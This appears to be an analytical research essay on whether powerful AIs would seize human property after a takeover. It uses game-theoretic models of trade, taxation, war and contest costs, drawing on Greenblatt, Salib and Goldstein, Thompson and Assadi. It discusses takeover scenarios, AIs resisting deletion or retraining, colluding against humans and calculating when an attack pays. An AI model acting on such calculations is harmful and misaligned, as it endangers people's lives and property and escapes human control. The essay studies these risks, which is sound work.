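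Christiano seems right that an AI can respect people's wishes without a perfect theory of what is good for them. If it isn't sure how to help, it can leave them alone, which is usually what property owners want from someone more powerful. But the AI could have other preferences about humans that outweigh its kindness. For example, a concern for humans of one part in a trillion wouldn't protect them if the AI had a slightly stronger wish to turn the Earth into a laboratory.

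Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on fatalities, thinks it about 85% likely that AIs that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about 20% likely that such a motive wouldn't be enough. Together, these estimates give a chance of around 70% that a small motive exists and is sufficient. A commenter who accepted the basic reasoning put the chance of even a small motive at no more than 10% to 15%, which would reduce the 70% to about 10%. Greenblatt's 85% includes cases in which the AI spares humans because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward it for doing so. The commenter thought it only about 1% likely that AIs would get enough concern for humans from their training.

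A small motive might not be enough if AIs were racing one another to expand, because an AI that slowed down for humans could lose a large part of its resources to its rivals. An AI might also never act on the motive. Greenblatt observes that human organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, though he thinks AIs might do better. And a small motive wouldn't stop AIs from killing people to win or keep power. Partly for this reason, he expects about half of all people to die if AIs take over, though he puts the chance of extinction at only 25%.

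### Alive but without property

An AI could keep people alive and still take everything they own. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AIs' resources, while keeping humans only as uploads, or computer emulations of their brains, might take around a trillionth. An AI with just enough concern to keep uploads could scan everyone's brain and then use the planet as it liked. One with slightly more concern might keep people in shelters while it boiled the oceans. Greenblatt counts uploads as survivors if they consent, but Soares says that most people he meets doubt that an upload would still be them.

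People would be more likely to keep their property if AIs cared about their wishes and not just their survival, since most people would ask to keep their homes. But respecting people's property can cost far more than keeping them alive. In year 50 of the growth example, humans own 0.09% of all wealth, which is almost a million times a billionth. An AI willing to give up only a billionth of its wealth for humans would let them live but cancel nearly all their shares.

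People might still live well, since a billionth of the Sun's output is about twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But they would depend on the AIs for it from year to year, and would have no legal claim to it if the AIs stopped caring.

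## Trading with, taxing or ignoring humans instead of robbing them

An AI that cares nothing for people may still leave them some property if they are worth more to it as workers, customers or taxpayers than as victims. So far, the decision rule has compared seizure with doing nothing. If humans who keep their property bring the AI a benefit B that it would lose by robbing them, it seizes only when

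V − C − qW > B

With V = 1, C = 0.1 and no risk, a benefit B above 0.9 protects human holdings from an agent of any size. Most proposed sources of B rely on human work, which may be worth very little once AIs can do it better.

### Comparative advantage

According to David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, which each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

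| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but it gives up 2.25 buns for every hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. Both can therefore gain by trading at two buns per hot dog. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, it saves one hour of work and Sylvania saves five.

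This shows that trading is better than not trading, but not that it is better than conquest. If Freedonia could save four hours of work by taking over Sylvania's land, it would prefer to do so as long as the conquest took less than three hours. Yudkowsky points out that the theory takes the continued existence of everyone's labour for granted, when workers need land and sunlight to live. It isn't always profitable to buy a horse enough hay to keep it alive, and Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land was.

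*why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that both sides in Ricardo's model can refuse to trade and live on their own. A dictator of England who conquered Portugal would still benefit from assigning work by comparative advantage, but the Portuguese might end up worse off. Horses could never refuse. A commenter notes that the United States had about 20 million horses in 1912, 4.5 million in 1959 and about 6.65 million more recently. Another suggests that people still keep them mainly because they enjoy riding.

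A person's diet supplies about 100 watts. If farming turns a thousandth of the light into food, feeding one person takes 100 kilowatts of sunlight. Solar panels that convert a fifth of that light would generate about 175 megawatt-hours a year, worth roughly $5,300 at $30 a megawatt-hour, before paying for the panels. A human worker would have to produce roughly that much to cover the value of the sunlight that grows their food. The average worker today produces several times as much. But if an AI could do the same work on one kilowatt, its electricity would cost about $260 a year, and nobody would pay a human much more than that plus the cost of the AI's hardware. The worker could still find a job, but the wage might not cover the value of the sunlight.

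A shortage of hardware could keep wages higher. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it may pay people to look after its servers, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, it would rather do the work itself, because humans get less done with the same energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

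They suggest that a more powerful AI might solve its energy problem, for instance by building fusion reactors, and then run short of chips. That could happen for a while, but AIs can build more chip factories, and an expanding agent eventually runs out of the energy and matter to build them. Humans need energy and matter too, so comparative advantage probably protects people best while chips are the bottleneck.

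AIs might also like having humans do certain things. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, made this point in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, noting that Amish people make a living partly by selling novelty items to customers who needn't care about the Amish. If AIs spent a thousandth of their income on human-made goods in year 50 of the growth example, they would pay humans about 149 a year, equal to a third of everything humans own. AIs could do this without caring about human welfare, but only if they had a taste for human work, and it is hard to say whether they would.

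### Contracts and the temptation to attack

Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it if it has the wrong goals. The AI has reason to resist, and governments would side with the company. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with these payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
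| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. A peace treaty doesn't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because the winner of a war would control any court that could enforce the treaty. Giving AIs a right not to be deleted may not solve it either, because the right benefits AIs only at human expense, so AIs might expect humans to withdraw it later.

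Property and contract rights allow many small, enforceable trades that benefit both sides. In the model, each side gains 3 units per trade, and an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001 units, more than it could get from a surprise attack.

This calculation gives distant trades the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future trades would generally just mean that more of them are needed, but that is true only if the discounting is mild. If each trade is worth δ times the one before it, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Humans and AIs that trade once a day can discount the future by up to about 20% a year and still prefer peace, but if they trade once a month, the limit is about 0.7% a year.

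Even then, peace isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 if it attacks too and nothing if it doesn't. Salib and Goldstein therefore see legal rights partly as a signal that humans intend to cooperate.

As human work loses value, the AI's gain from each trade shrinks. If it falls from 3 units to 0.003, the AI needs about 1.7 million trades to match an attack worth 5,000, and if it falls to zero, no number of trades is enough. The gain from attacking may shrink too if humans own less, but a fall in the value of their labour doesn't by itself make their land less useful. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails once humans have nothing to offer. Humans could sell land and other resources, but this would only delay the problem until the AIs had bought them all.

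One suggested remedy is to forbid AIs from getting better at valuable tasks that humans still do best. This would keep human work useful, but as the AIs' other abilities improved, they would lose more from the ban and have more reason to evade it or have it repealed.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for a long time have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who were randomly given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is encouraging for the period when humans and AIs still gain from trade, but we can infer little from it about what happens afterwards.

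### Sanctions, flight and taxes

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) asks what would restrain an AI that gives human welfare no weight. In his example, the AI needs zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. He works through four cases, each worse for humans than the last.

In the first case, governments can still punish theft. The AI gains most by stealing the zinc unpunished, less by buying it, and least by stealing it and being punished, so it buys the zinc if it expects punishment. But humans will punish the AI only if doing so costs them less than tolerating the theft. If a prosecution costs 2, for example, the threat protects holdings worth 10 but not holdings worth 1. Thompson accepts that people might tolerate some theft by AIs, as societies tolerate some crime. Small holdings may therefore be less safe than large ones, unless people punish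 minor thefts to deter later ones.

In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control neighbouring areas. If the local AI takes everything, people move some of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. A patient AI therefore takes only part of what they have, which Thompson calls skimming. This protects people who can take their wealth with them, unlike farmers, who would have to leave their fields behind.

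In the third case, people have nowhere to go, perhaps because the AIs collude or because one of them dominates the rest. The AI may still prefer to tax them, because people who lose everything have little reason to produce more. Let S be what the AI gets in the first period if it takes everything, s what it gets in each later period, and T what it could collect in tax every period. Let δ now be the value to the AI of a unit received next period relative to one received today. It prefers to tax when

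T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left side is the discounted drop in what the AI can take next period, and the right side is what it gains today by taking everything instead of taxing. For example, if S = 100, T = 30 and s = 5, δ must be at least 70/95, or about 0.74. Taxes are worth 150 to the AI and theft 120 if δ is 0.8, but taxes are worth 100 and theft about 112 if δ is 0.7. The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals takes only part of what people have or all of it.

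Thompson expects AIs to be patient because they have no natural lifespan and can keep backups of themselves. He warns that training AIs to care only about the near future, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could make them more likely to take everything at once.

But even a long-lived AI may be unwilling to wait for zinc. If its stock of machines doubles every year, 50 units of zinc today are as useful as 100 next year. Its δ for zinc is 0.5, even if it cares about all future years equally, so in this example it takes everything. If its stock grows by 30% a year, its δ is about 0.77, so it prefers to tax. Humans could therefore be in more danger from a fast-growing AI than from a slow-growing one that is just as patient.

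The condition doesn't depend on the AI's own wealth. If S, T and s all fall to a thousandth of their former values, δ still has to be at least 0.74, so a small human share makes no difference here as long as collecting the tax has no fixed costs. But the result also shows that an AI can want every unit it can get and still leave people most of what they produce.

Thompson calls taxation a kind of theft, since people get nothing in return. He thinks an AI might limit its own power, for instance by promising a fixed tax schedule, so that people invest more and it collects more in the long run. He similarly argues that an AI that enslaved people would keep them healthy and educated if this made them more productive. In both examples, the AI protects people for their future output, so it would have no such reason to look after those who can't work.

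### Ignoring people who have little to steal

In Thompson's fourth case, the AI has only one chance to take from humans, perhaps because many AIs have a weak hold on the same people. The AI then gains nothing by leaving them enough to produce more later. Thompson borrows a solution from research on bandits and traders in west central Africa. People produce only enough to live on, and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance.

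The following numbers illustrate the AI's choices, where β is the value of a later delivery relative to an immediate one:

| What humans have produced | AI steals | AI ignores them | AI trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large surplus | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Only enough to live on | 5 | 10 | 50β, paying in advance |

If there is a surplus, the AI steals it. Without a surplus, it pays in advance when β is at least 0.2 and otherwise leaves people alone. It doesn't steal in that case because it could use the same energy, computing power and attention to earn 10 elsewhere.

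This is the closest Thompson comes to the small-share argument, but he avoids its main mistake by comparing what people own with what the AI gives up to rob them, not with everything the AI owns. As with limited attention, though, the protection ends once the AI can cheaply add capacity. If it could build extra machines for the robbery at a cost of 2, it would gain 3.

The strategy also keeps people poor unless the AI agrees to pay. They all have to hold back, because anyone who builds up a surplus becomes worth robbing. The AI, in turn, has to trust them to deliver what it pays for. Thompson assumes that people who took the money and produced nothing would regret it, because the AI would seize the little they had. But if making the zinc takes more effort than those belongings are worth, they might prefer to break their promise, and an AI that expected this would not pay in advance.

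### Land that already exists

People can refuse to produce more goods, but they can't withhold land, sunlight or the atoms in their bodies that way. Even zinc is an awkward example, because the ore is already in the ground and an AI could mine it.

Land changes the choice between taxing and taking everything. Thompson treats s as what the AI can still take from people who have lost the will to produce. But if the AI evicts them and uses their land itself, s also includes what it can produce there. With S at 100 and T at 30, this has a large effect:

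| What the AI gets each period after seizure (s) | Lowest δ at which it prefers to tax |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 30 or more | None |

Thompson assumes that T, the tax the AI would collect, is larger than s, what it could make from the land itself. Once the AI can make as much from the land as it would collect in tax, it prefers to take the land, however patient it is. This could happen simply because human work loses value. For example, if people can pay only 4 in tax but the AI could make 5 from their land, it evicts them.

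The fourth case changes in the same way. Subsistence farmers may own almost nothing they could sell, but they still occupy their fields. If those fields are worth 50 to the AI, robbing the farmers brings in 55 instead of 5, so ignoring them no longer makes sense.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. That may be true if the AI mainly wants what people produce. But if it can use their land more profitably than they can, only the threat of punishment still protects the owners, because neither leaving nor the AI's patience saves the land.

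Thompson also briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that needs nothing humans have. It would have little reason to steal, but it might still harm people, for instance through pollution. He suggests that humans could pay it to do less damage if they could define and enforce the deal cheaply enough. They would have more reason to find a way to pay if the harm were greater.

It is unclear, though, what humans could offer an AI that wants nothing they have. If it does want something, they may not have enough of it. In year 50 of the growth example, all human holdings are worth 434. If AIs gained 1,000 by releasing waste heat that made the Earth uninhabitable, humans couldn't pay them enough to stop, even with everything they owned. An AI could also take the payment and then threaten to pollute more.

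### Compromise and war

Barnett's main objection to Yudkowsky is that war tends to cost more than compromise, an argument that doesn't depend on comparative advantage. He notes that workers trade with billionaires, and that countries with tiny armies, or none, trade with much stronger ones without being invaded. He thinks the stronger side usually holds back because of that cost, not out of generosity. He expects AIs to develop within an existing legal system and get rich by making deals, because this would be cheaper than overthrowing the system.

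A critic replied that the modern world is unusually peaceful partly because skilled labour is expensive and resources are cheap, and that AI could reverse those relative prices. Barnett answered that expensive factories would also discourage war, since the other side could destroy them in a counter-attack. This is a good reason for evenly matched powers to avoid war, but it matters less if humans can't reach the factories.

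Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* makes Barnett's point precise with a standard bargaining model. Two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. War destroys a fraction d of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. If the AIs win with probability p, war is worth p(1 − d) to them and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humans. These add up to 1 − d, so some peaceful division is always better for both. For example, if the AIs have a 90% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the pot, war is worth 0.72 to them and 0.08 to humans. Both sides would prefer any deal that gives humans between 8% and 28% of the pot.

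In the model, a small human share can deter war because d is a fraction of everything, including what the AIs own, as in Jackson and Morelli's model. If humans own 0.09% of the pot, the AIs already have 99.91%, so a war that destroyed even 0.1% of the pot would leave them with less, even if they were certain to win. But if war destroyed only one part in 100,000 of the pot and the AIs had a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing, war would be worth 0.99998 to them, compared with the 0.9991 they already have, and they would attack.

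Goldstein applies the model only to AIs with roughly human-level power. He notes that conflict becomes less damaging as the gap in power grows. A far more powerful AI may therefore have little reason to bargain with humans.

Human output doesn't appear in this model either. Humans get a share because they might win a war or destroy something valuable while losing one, so they could keep that share even if their work became worthless. Trade would give AIs another reason to keep the peace, and Goldstein recommends more trade. But if humans lost both their economic value and their ability to fight back, the AIs would have no reason to offer them anything.

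Goldstein thinks there is a significant chance that humans and AIs would fail to make or keep a deal, even when it would benefit both sides. They might disagree about who would win a war. If the AIs think they have a 90% chance and humans think their own chance is 40%, the AIs want at least 72% of the pot and humans want at least 32%, which adds up to 104%. Such disagreements are likely because AI abilities are hard to measure and humans and AIs have never fought a war they could learn from.

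The balance of power may also shift. Suppose humans have a 70% chance of winning today but only a 10% chance in ten years. War is worth 0.56 to them now, but in ten years they might have to accept a deal that leaves them 8%. The AIs could promise them more, but would have little reason to keep the promise once they were stronger. Humans might therefore attack early, and AIs that expected this might attack first. Goldstein suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities to avoid this. The same problem makes it risky to rely on an early promise by AIs to respect human property forever.

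Finally, humans and AIs may find it hard to limit a war once it starts. In human wars, coastlines and the distinction between soldiers and civilians give both sides obvious limits. AIs may have no civilians or territory, so Goldstein proposes giving them some land, such as Antarctica. Ordinary property boundaries might also help, because AIs that owned land could lose it if both sides stopped respecting those boundaries.

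Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, discusses AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that AIs with almost any goal will tend to protect themselves and seek resources. Shulman argues that AIs that could plausibly defeat humanity, but couldn't be confident of it, are less dangerous than Omohundro's argument suggests, because they are less likely to succeed and have less reason to try. Whether they try depends on how much they value cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression.

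If the AI values these outcomes at c, a and f respectively, it attacks only when its chance of success is greater than

(c − f)/(a − f)

If an AI agent values a successful seizure at 100, cooperation at 60 and a failed attempt at 0, it gains from attempting seizure only when its chance of success is above 60%. If humans can credibly offer it a deal worth 90, that chance must be above 90%. Shulman suggests that if people can't make AIs reliably safe, they could build ones whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and commit themselves to making cooperation almost as attractive as victory. The first measure doesn't help with an agent that wants to keep expanding.

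If human work becomes worthless, humans have less to offer, but an AI may still benefit a lot from cooperating because it keeps what it already owns. This deters it from attacking only if failure would put that wealth at risk. If the AI would gain 1 by succeeding and lose only machines worth 0.1 by failing, a 10% chance of success would be enough to make an attack worthwhile.

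## What seizure costs and who pays

Great wealth makes an AI cautious about seizing human property only if some cost of seizure grows with that wealth. Most of the costs depend instead on the property humans hold, and these costs tend to fall as AIs get stronger.

| Cost | What it grows with | What happens as AIs pull ahead of humans |
|---|---|---|
| Armed resistance | The holdings, and how hard owners fight for them | Falls quickly |
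| Sabotage of AI property | AI wealth within human reach | Falls if AIs guard it well |
| Damage to what is taken | The holdings | Usually falls |
| Administration | The number of owners and plots | Falls as AI labour gets cheaper |
| Retaliation by other AIs | The taker's wealth, if they can confiscate it | Depends on the other AIs, not on humans |
| Lost confidence in property | Perhaps the whole economy | Lasts while AIs depend on one another |

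### Overcoming resistance

Economists often model a fight with a formula named after Gordon Tullock. If the AI commits resources a and humans commit h, the AI wins with probability

a^γ / (a^γ + h^γ)

where γ measures how much an advantage in resources counts. An AI that commits ten times as much as humans wins 76% of the time if γ is 0.5, 91% if it is 1 and 99% if it is 2. As *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) points out, multiplying both sides' resources by the same number leaves the chances unchanged. Growth that enriches humans and AIs equally therefore makes humans no safer, and a falling human share makes them easier to defeat.

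Suppose γ is 1 and both sides value the holdings at V. Each unit of spending buys the AI R times as much fighting strength as it buys humans. If each side spends what is best for it given the other's spending, the AI wins with probability R/(1 + R), and each side spends V × R/(1 + R)².

| AI's advantage (R) | AI's chance of winning | AI's spending, as a share of V | AI's average net gain, as a share of V |
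|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 91% | 8.3% | 83% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 99.98% |

A stronger AI spends less on seizing human property, because humans gain so little by fighting that they hardly try. The cost is proportional to the human holdings and doesn't depend on the AI's own wealth.

Other versions of the model change the numbers more than the conclusion. In *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025), each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, and the odds rise only with the square root of the advantage. An AI with a 10,000-fold advantage would have odds of 100 to 1 and spend about 0.5% of V. *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023) discusses a form, first studied by Hirshleifer, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two efforts rather than their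 ratio. In its simplest version, an AI that commits seven units more than humans wins 99.9% of the time, whether humans commit one unit or a thousand, and those seven units cost less as machines get cheaper.

People might also fight much harder than assumed in the table, since their lives may depend on what they own. If they value their holdings a hundred times as much as the AI does, the AI needs a hundred times the advantage for the same odds, though people can't spend more than they have.

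So far, a defeated AI loses only what it spent on the fight. Suppose it would also lose everything it owns. A richer AI has more to lose, but it also has reason to send a larger army. In the model with γ at 1, it spends enough that its risk of defeat, q, falls in proportion as its wealth, W, rises. If the AI is much richer than humans, its expected loss from defeat, which is qW in the decision rule, therefore stays at about V/R however rich it is. It spends about another V/R on fighting, so attack is profitable whenever R is above 2.

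If humans who won could keep the AI's wealth, they would be fighting for a far larger prize, and the AI would need to be about 2W/V times as effective per unit spent. For an AI a thousand times richer than its victims, that is 2,000 times as effective. Growth would then make humans safer, unless AI weapons improved just as fast.

The risk of sabotage can also make a rich AI cautious. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, noted that a weaker group can do more damage by breaking AI property as that property becomes more valuable. Assadi agreed, and added that insurgents often inflict heavy losses on the winner of a war. But both accepted that AIs might be much better at security. Humans could perhaps threaten nearby data centres, but not solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

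### Damage and administration

Fighting usually destroys some of the property being fought over, but if the loss is proportional to the size of the holdings, it protects small holdings no better than large ones. Owners can do more damage on purpose. Assadi imagines weaker AIs blowing up their data centre when they are about to lose it, so that nothing is left to steal. Humans could burn down a factory for the same reason, but they can't do much to ore, land or sunlight, and a much faster AI might act before they could start the fire.

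Someone also has to find the owners, move them, guard the sites and keep the power stations running. The cost of this work depends more on the number of people than on their wealth. Alaska has about 740,000 residents, so its $1 trillion is about $1.35 million each. Spending $10,000 to remove each resident would use less than 1% of the proceeds. A removal cost of $10,000 would protect a family whose plot was worth $5,000, at least until AI labour reduced that cost to $10.

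### Lost confidence in property

Assadi's argument about Alaska concerns a different cost, a fall in the value of the takers' own property. In the earlier example, a fall of about 0.7% would cancel what the other states gained by taking Alaska's $1 trillion. If those states became a thousand times richer while Alaska stayed the same, a fall of 0.0007% would be enough. The small-share argument is strongest here because this cost grows with the takers' total wealth.

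But it grows that way only if the loss of confidence doesn't shrink in proportion to the seizure. Suppose that taking 10% of all wealth lowers the value of the rest by about 10%, while taking 0.1% lowers it by about 0.1%. The takers then lose about as much as they gain at any scale, and a small share protects humans no better than a larger one. Assadi's argument works only if other owners react to the broken rule rather than to the amount taken. That is plausible for a bank caught stealing $50 from one customer, since the other customers would worry about far more than $50, but it is less plausible if the other owners can easily find reasons to think it won't happen to them.

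His main evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, which nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. In the AXRP interview, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people. The civil war at the time must account for some of this. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people running the farms and factories, whereas AIs that robbed humans who no longer produced anything would not lose any human output.

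Filan himself raised the objection that if AIs do all the useful work, they could rob the humans without robbing any productive AI. Assadi replied by imagining three kinds of AI, from A, the weakest, to C, the strongest. The A AIs work today, but they will eventually become obsolete and live on their savings, as the humans do. A rule that allows robbing those who no longer do useful work would therefore threaten anyone who expects to become obsolete.

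The strongest AIs may have no such fear, but they might still need the work of weaker AIs. In year 50 of the growth example, AIs earn about 149,000 a year. If the weaker AIs receive 40% of that and demand 1% more because their savings are no longer safe, the extra wages come to about 600 a year, which is more than the 434 that all human holdings are worth.

Filan answered that the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones too, and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi thought this would achieve little if the economy needs small, cheap models for simple tasks, because the winners would have to rebuild them.

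### What the argument needs

Assadi says that existing property rights will survive only if AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to some other arrangement. He considers property rights for a single superintelligence, for AIs with superhuman skill at coordinating, and for AIs in general. His case for thinking that none of these would replace the present system needs three conditions:

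- There are many AIs at different levels of ability, and none can win alone.
- AIs still have trouble coordinating. They may hide what they know, or be unable to bind themselves to a promise.
- AIs improve gradually enough to become part of human property law before they outgrow any need for humans.

A sudden takeoff would break the third condition and probably the first. In January 2026, Assadi gave a 5% to 10% chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs improve AI software ever faster without new chips. Such an explosion depends on whether each doubling of research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. He thinks that may well have been true of recent AI, but that progress would be harder without more chips and outside data. He calls the underlying estimates extremely noisy, so a range of 5% to 10% seems too precise.

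Some people expect AIs to read each other's code and so make promises they can't break. Assadi objects that neural networks are opaque even to themselves. He also considers "treaty bots", AIs that the parties to a deal build together to enforce it, but one party might hide a back door in them. These are good reasons to expect some failures of coordination, but robbing humans might take much less coordination than a perfect treaty. AIs would have to agree to exclude humans and go on trusting each other, but they wouldn't have to solve every other problem between them.

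Assadi doubts that AIs would naturally unite against humans, since mixed groups of humans and AIs might compete with one another instead. He also warns that denying AIs all rights could unite them against humans by giving them a common grievance.

Filan's most awkward challenge in the AXRP interview was that most people don't spare pigs to set a good example for future AIs, as they might if they were restrained by the fear of being treated the same way later. His impression was that vegetarians are a minority even among people who work on AI risk. Assadi replied that animals can't understand an offer to trade and don't respect a rule against killing. He added that most people have never thought about what example they are setting, whereas AIs will know that better AIs are coming. He compared humans to a man selling ice cream on a beach, who couldn't follow Amazon's corporate structure but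 keeps his property anyway.

The comparison shows that owners don't need to be equally sophisticated to keep their property. But Amazon and the ice cream seller live under a state that is stronger than both, and the seller's customers vote. The pigs are a better test of whether fear of a bad precedent is enough on its own. So far that fear has had little effect, although Assadi said that perhaps he should go back to being vegetarian.

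Filan also suggested that AIs might eventually become as good as physics allows, or be easy to upgrade, and so never face obsolescence. Assadi answered that fashions and social habits would keep changing, so even a perfectly engineered AI could find itself suited to work no longer in demand. He added that if AIs can be upgraded indefinitely, perhaps humans can be too. He acknowledged that both replies are speculative.

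### One AI gains and the rest pay

Like the small firm in the earlier example, a single AI might gain by robbing humans even if AIs as a group would lose. An AI that owns a share s of the economy bears only that share of the general loss, D. It therefore seizes when

V − C > sD

If the net gain is 0.9 and the general loss is 10, any AI that owns less than 9% of the economy gains more than it loses.

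Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, described the same problem among bandits. Roving bandits who compete to steal destroy people's reason to invest, which leaves little for anyone. A "stationary bandit" who monopolises theft does better by stealing through regular taxes and keeping order. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, call his stake in the territory's output "encompassing" and find that it limits how much he takes.

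An AI with a large stake in the economy might likewise leave humans alone to keep other AIs investing. But this reason weakens if its stake is too large, since an AI that owned everything would have no other investors to frighten. If the damage from seizure falls on the AI's dealings with others, its loss is roughly proportional to s(1 − s), its own share of the economy times everyone else's. The loss is greatest when the AI owns half the economy and near zero when it owns almost none or almost all of it.

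AIs could police one another to prevent seizures, as Assadi suggested in the interview. Suppose a seizure would cost AIs 10 in total, and they could prevent it by spending 2. They would be better off as a group if they did. But an AI with 1% of the economy would lose only 0.1 from the seizure, so it won't pay the 2 by itself. AIs would need something like a shared police force that everyone has to fund.

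The police would also need to be able to impose a fine large enough to deter seizure. If a seizure brings in 0.9 and the police catch half of all offenders, the fine has to be above 1.8. A firm worth 10 could pay that, but a shell company worth 0.5 could not. A large AI could set up such a company, use it to seize property and move the proceeds out before anyone noticed. To deter this, the police would have to trace the money back to whoever was behind the company. Penalties would then grow with the taker's wealth however weak humans had become, which the small-share argument requires.

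Policing is hardest when the offender is the strongest party, or when it runs the police. *Pillage and property* (2006) studies an economy without police, where any coalition can rob a weaker one without losing anything. In one version, a coalition's power is its total wealth. Suppose a large AI owns 50, a smaller AI owns 25 and humans own 25. If the large AI robbed the humans, it would have 75 and could then rob the smaller AI too. So the smaller AI joins the humans, and their combined 50 is enough to hold off the large AI.

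Now suppose the three own 50, 49 and 1. The smaller AI can take the humans' 1 unit, which leaves both AIs with 50. Neither can rob the other, so the large AI has no reason to step in. In this model, others protect a small owner only while they need its share to balance someone stronger, and they need it less often as that share shrinks.

### Taxes, dilution and new rules

AIs that control the law can take property legally by taxing it. Suppose a plot of land rents for $10,000 a year and buyers want a 5% return, so it sells for $200,000. An annual tax of $8,000 lowers the price to $40,000, and a tax of $10,000 lowers it to zero. The owner can't escape the loss by selling, because any buyer would owe the same tax. If the revenue from the $10,000 tax goes to AIs, they have taken the full value of the land without evicting the owner.

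A land tax could apply to everybody at the same rate, but AIs would get back what they paid on their own land and humans would not. If the tax were based on what servers could earn in the same space, few residents could afford it, since an ordinary flat has room for several hundred server racks. A tax on matter would go further, since people would owe it on the carbon in their own bodies.

People can pay rising taxes without working, as long as their savings keep up with the tax. Shares in the whole economy, or something scarce such as gold, might keep up because their value grows as the economy grows. But if savings grow by 3% a year and the tax by 30%, as wealth does in the growth example, a tax that starts at 1% of someone's savings will exceed all of them within twenty years. AIs that wanted the land could also raise the tax rate until people gave it up.

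Defenders of property rights reply that others could do the same to those AIs. A group that could gain from a new tax might not pass it, because its members don't know who will hold power next. On this view, property is secure when power shifts unpredictably and owners either dislike risk or gain a lot from trade and investment. Sceptics answer that nobody has said how much AIs must dislike risk, or how large those gains must be, for this to protect people who contribute nothing. Until someone does, the argument shows only that secure property is possible.

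Taxes are also a problem for Assadi's argument, because they need not damage confidence much. Every working property system has taxes, and an AI with a good income could pay one. Retired AIs living on savings would have more reason to object, since they would be in the same position as humans. Whether a tax passes might then depend on how much influence the retired AIs keep.

Assadi's argument is mainly about total expropriation. In the AXRP interview, he agreed that taking part of a weaker group's property can be economically rational, and he expects some people to lose property in future wars and revolutions. But partial losses add up, even if no single one is as alarming as the seizure of Alaska. A government that took 2% of human holdings every year would leave 36% after fifty years and 13% after a hundred.

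Dilution can be just as gradual. Suppose a company gives its AI managers new shares equal to 5% of the total each year. After fifty years, the original shareholders own less than 9% of the company. They may still be richer than before if the company has grown, which makes the loss easy to overlook. Their best protection is probably to hold the same shares as powerful AIs, who would be diluted along with them and would want to stop it. They would lose that protection if the company bought the AIs' support with some of the new shares.

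AIs could also rewrite the rules of ownership so that humans fail to meet them. For example, a law might require owners to answer any claim to their land within a minute or forfeit it. AIs could do this easily, but humans would have to hire AI agents to watch for claims day and night, and would then depend on the agents' honesty as well as the law.

### Many chances to seize

Even a low risk of seizure becomes serious if AIs keep getting new chances. Caplan's warning about ems on Econlib (2016) is an example. If each generation has an independent 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance that it happens within n generations is

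1 − 0.995ⁿ

The total risk is 39% over 100 generations (about one human year), 63% over two years and more than 99% over ten. To keep the total below 1% over 100 generations, the risk per generation would have to be below about 0.01%.

The same arithmetic applies to many AIs at once. Filan suggested in the AXRP interview that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of trying some expropriation. With a thousand independent AIs, at least one would almost certainly try. He worried that others would then follow, since the rule would already be broken. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and replied that AIs might police each other. If policing stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, Caplan's 39% would drop to about 0.5%.

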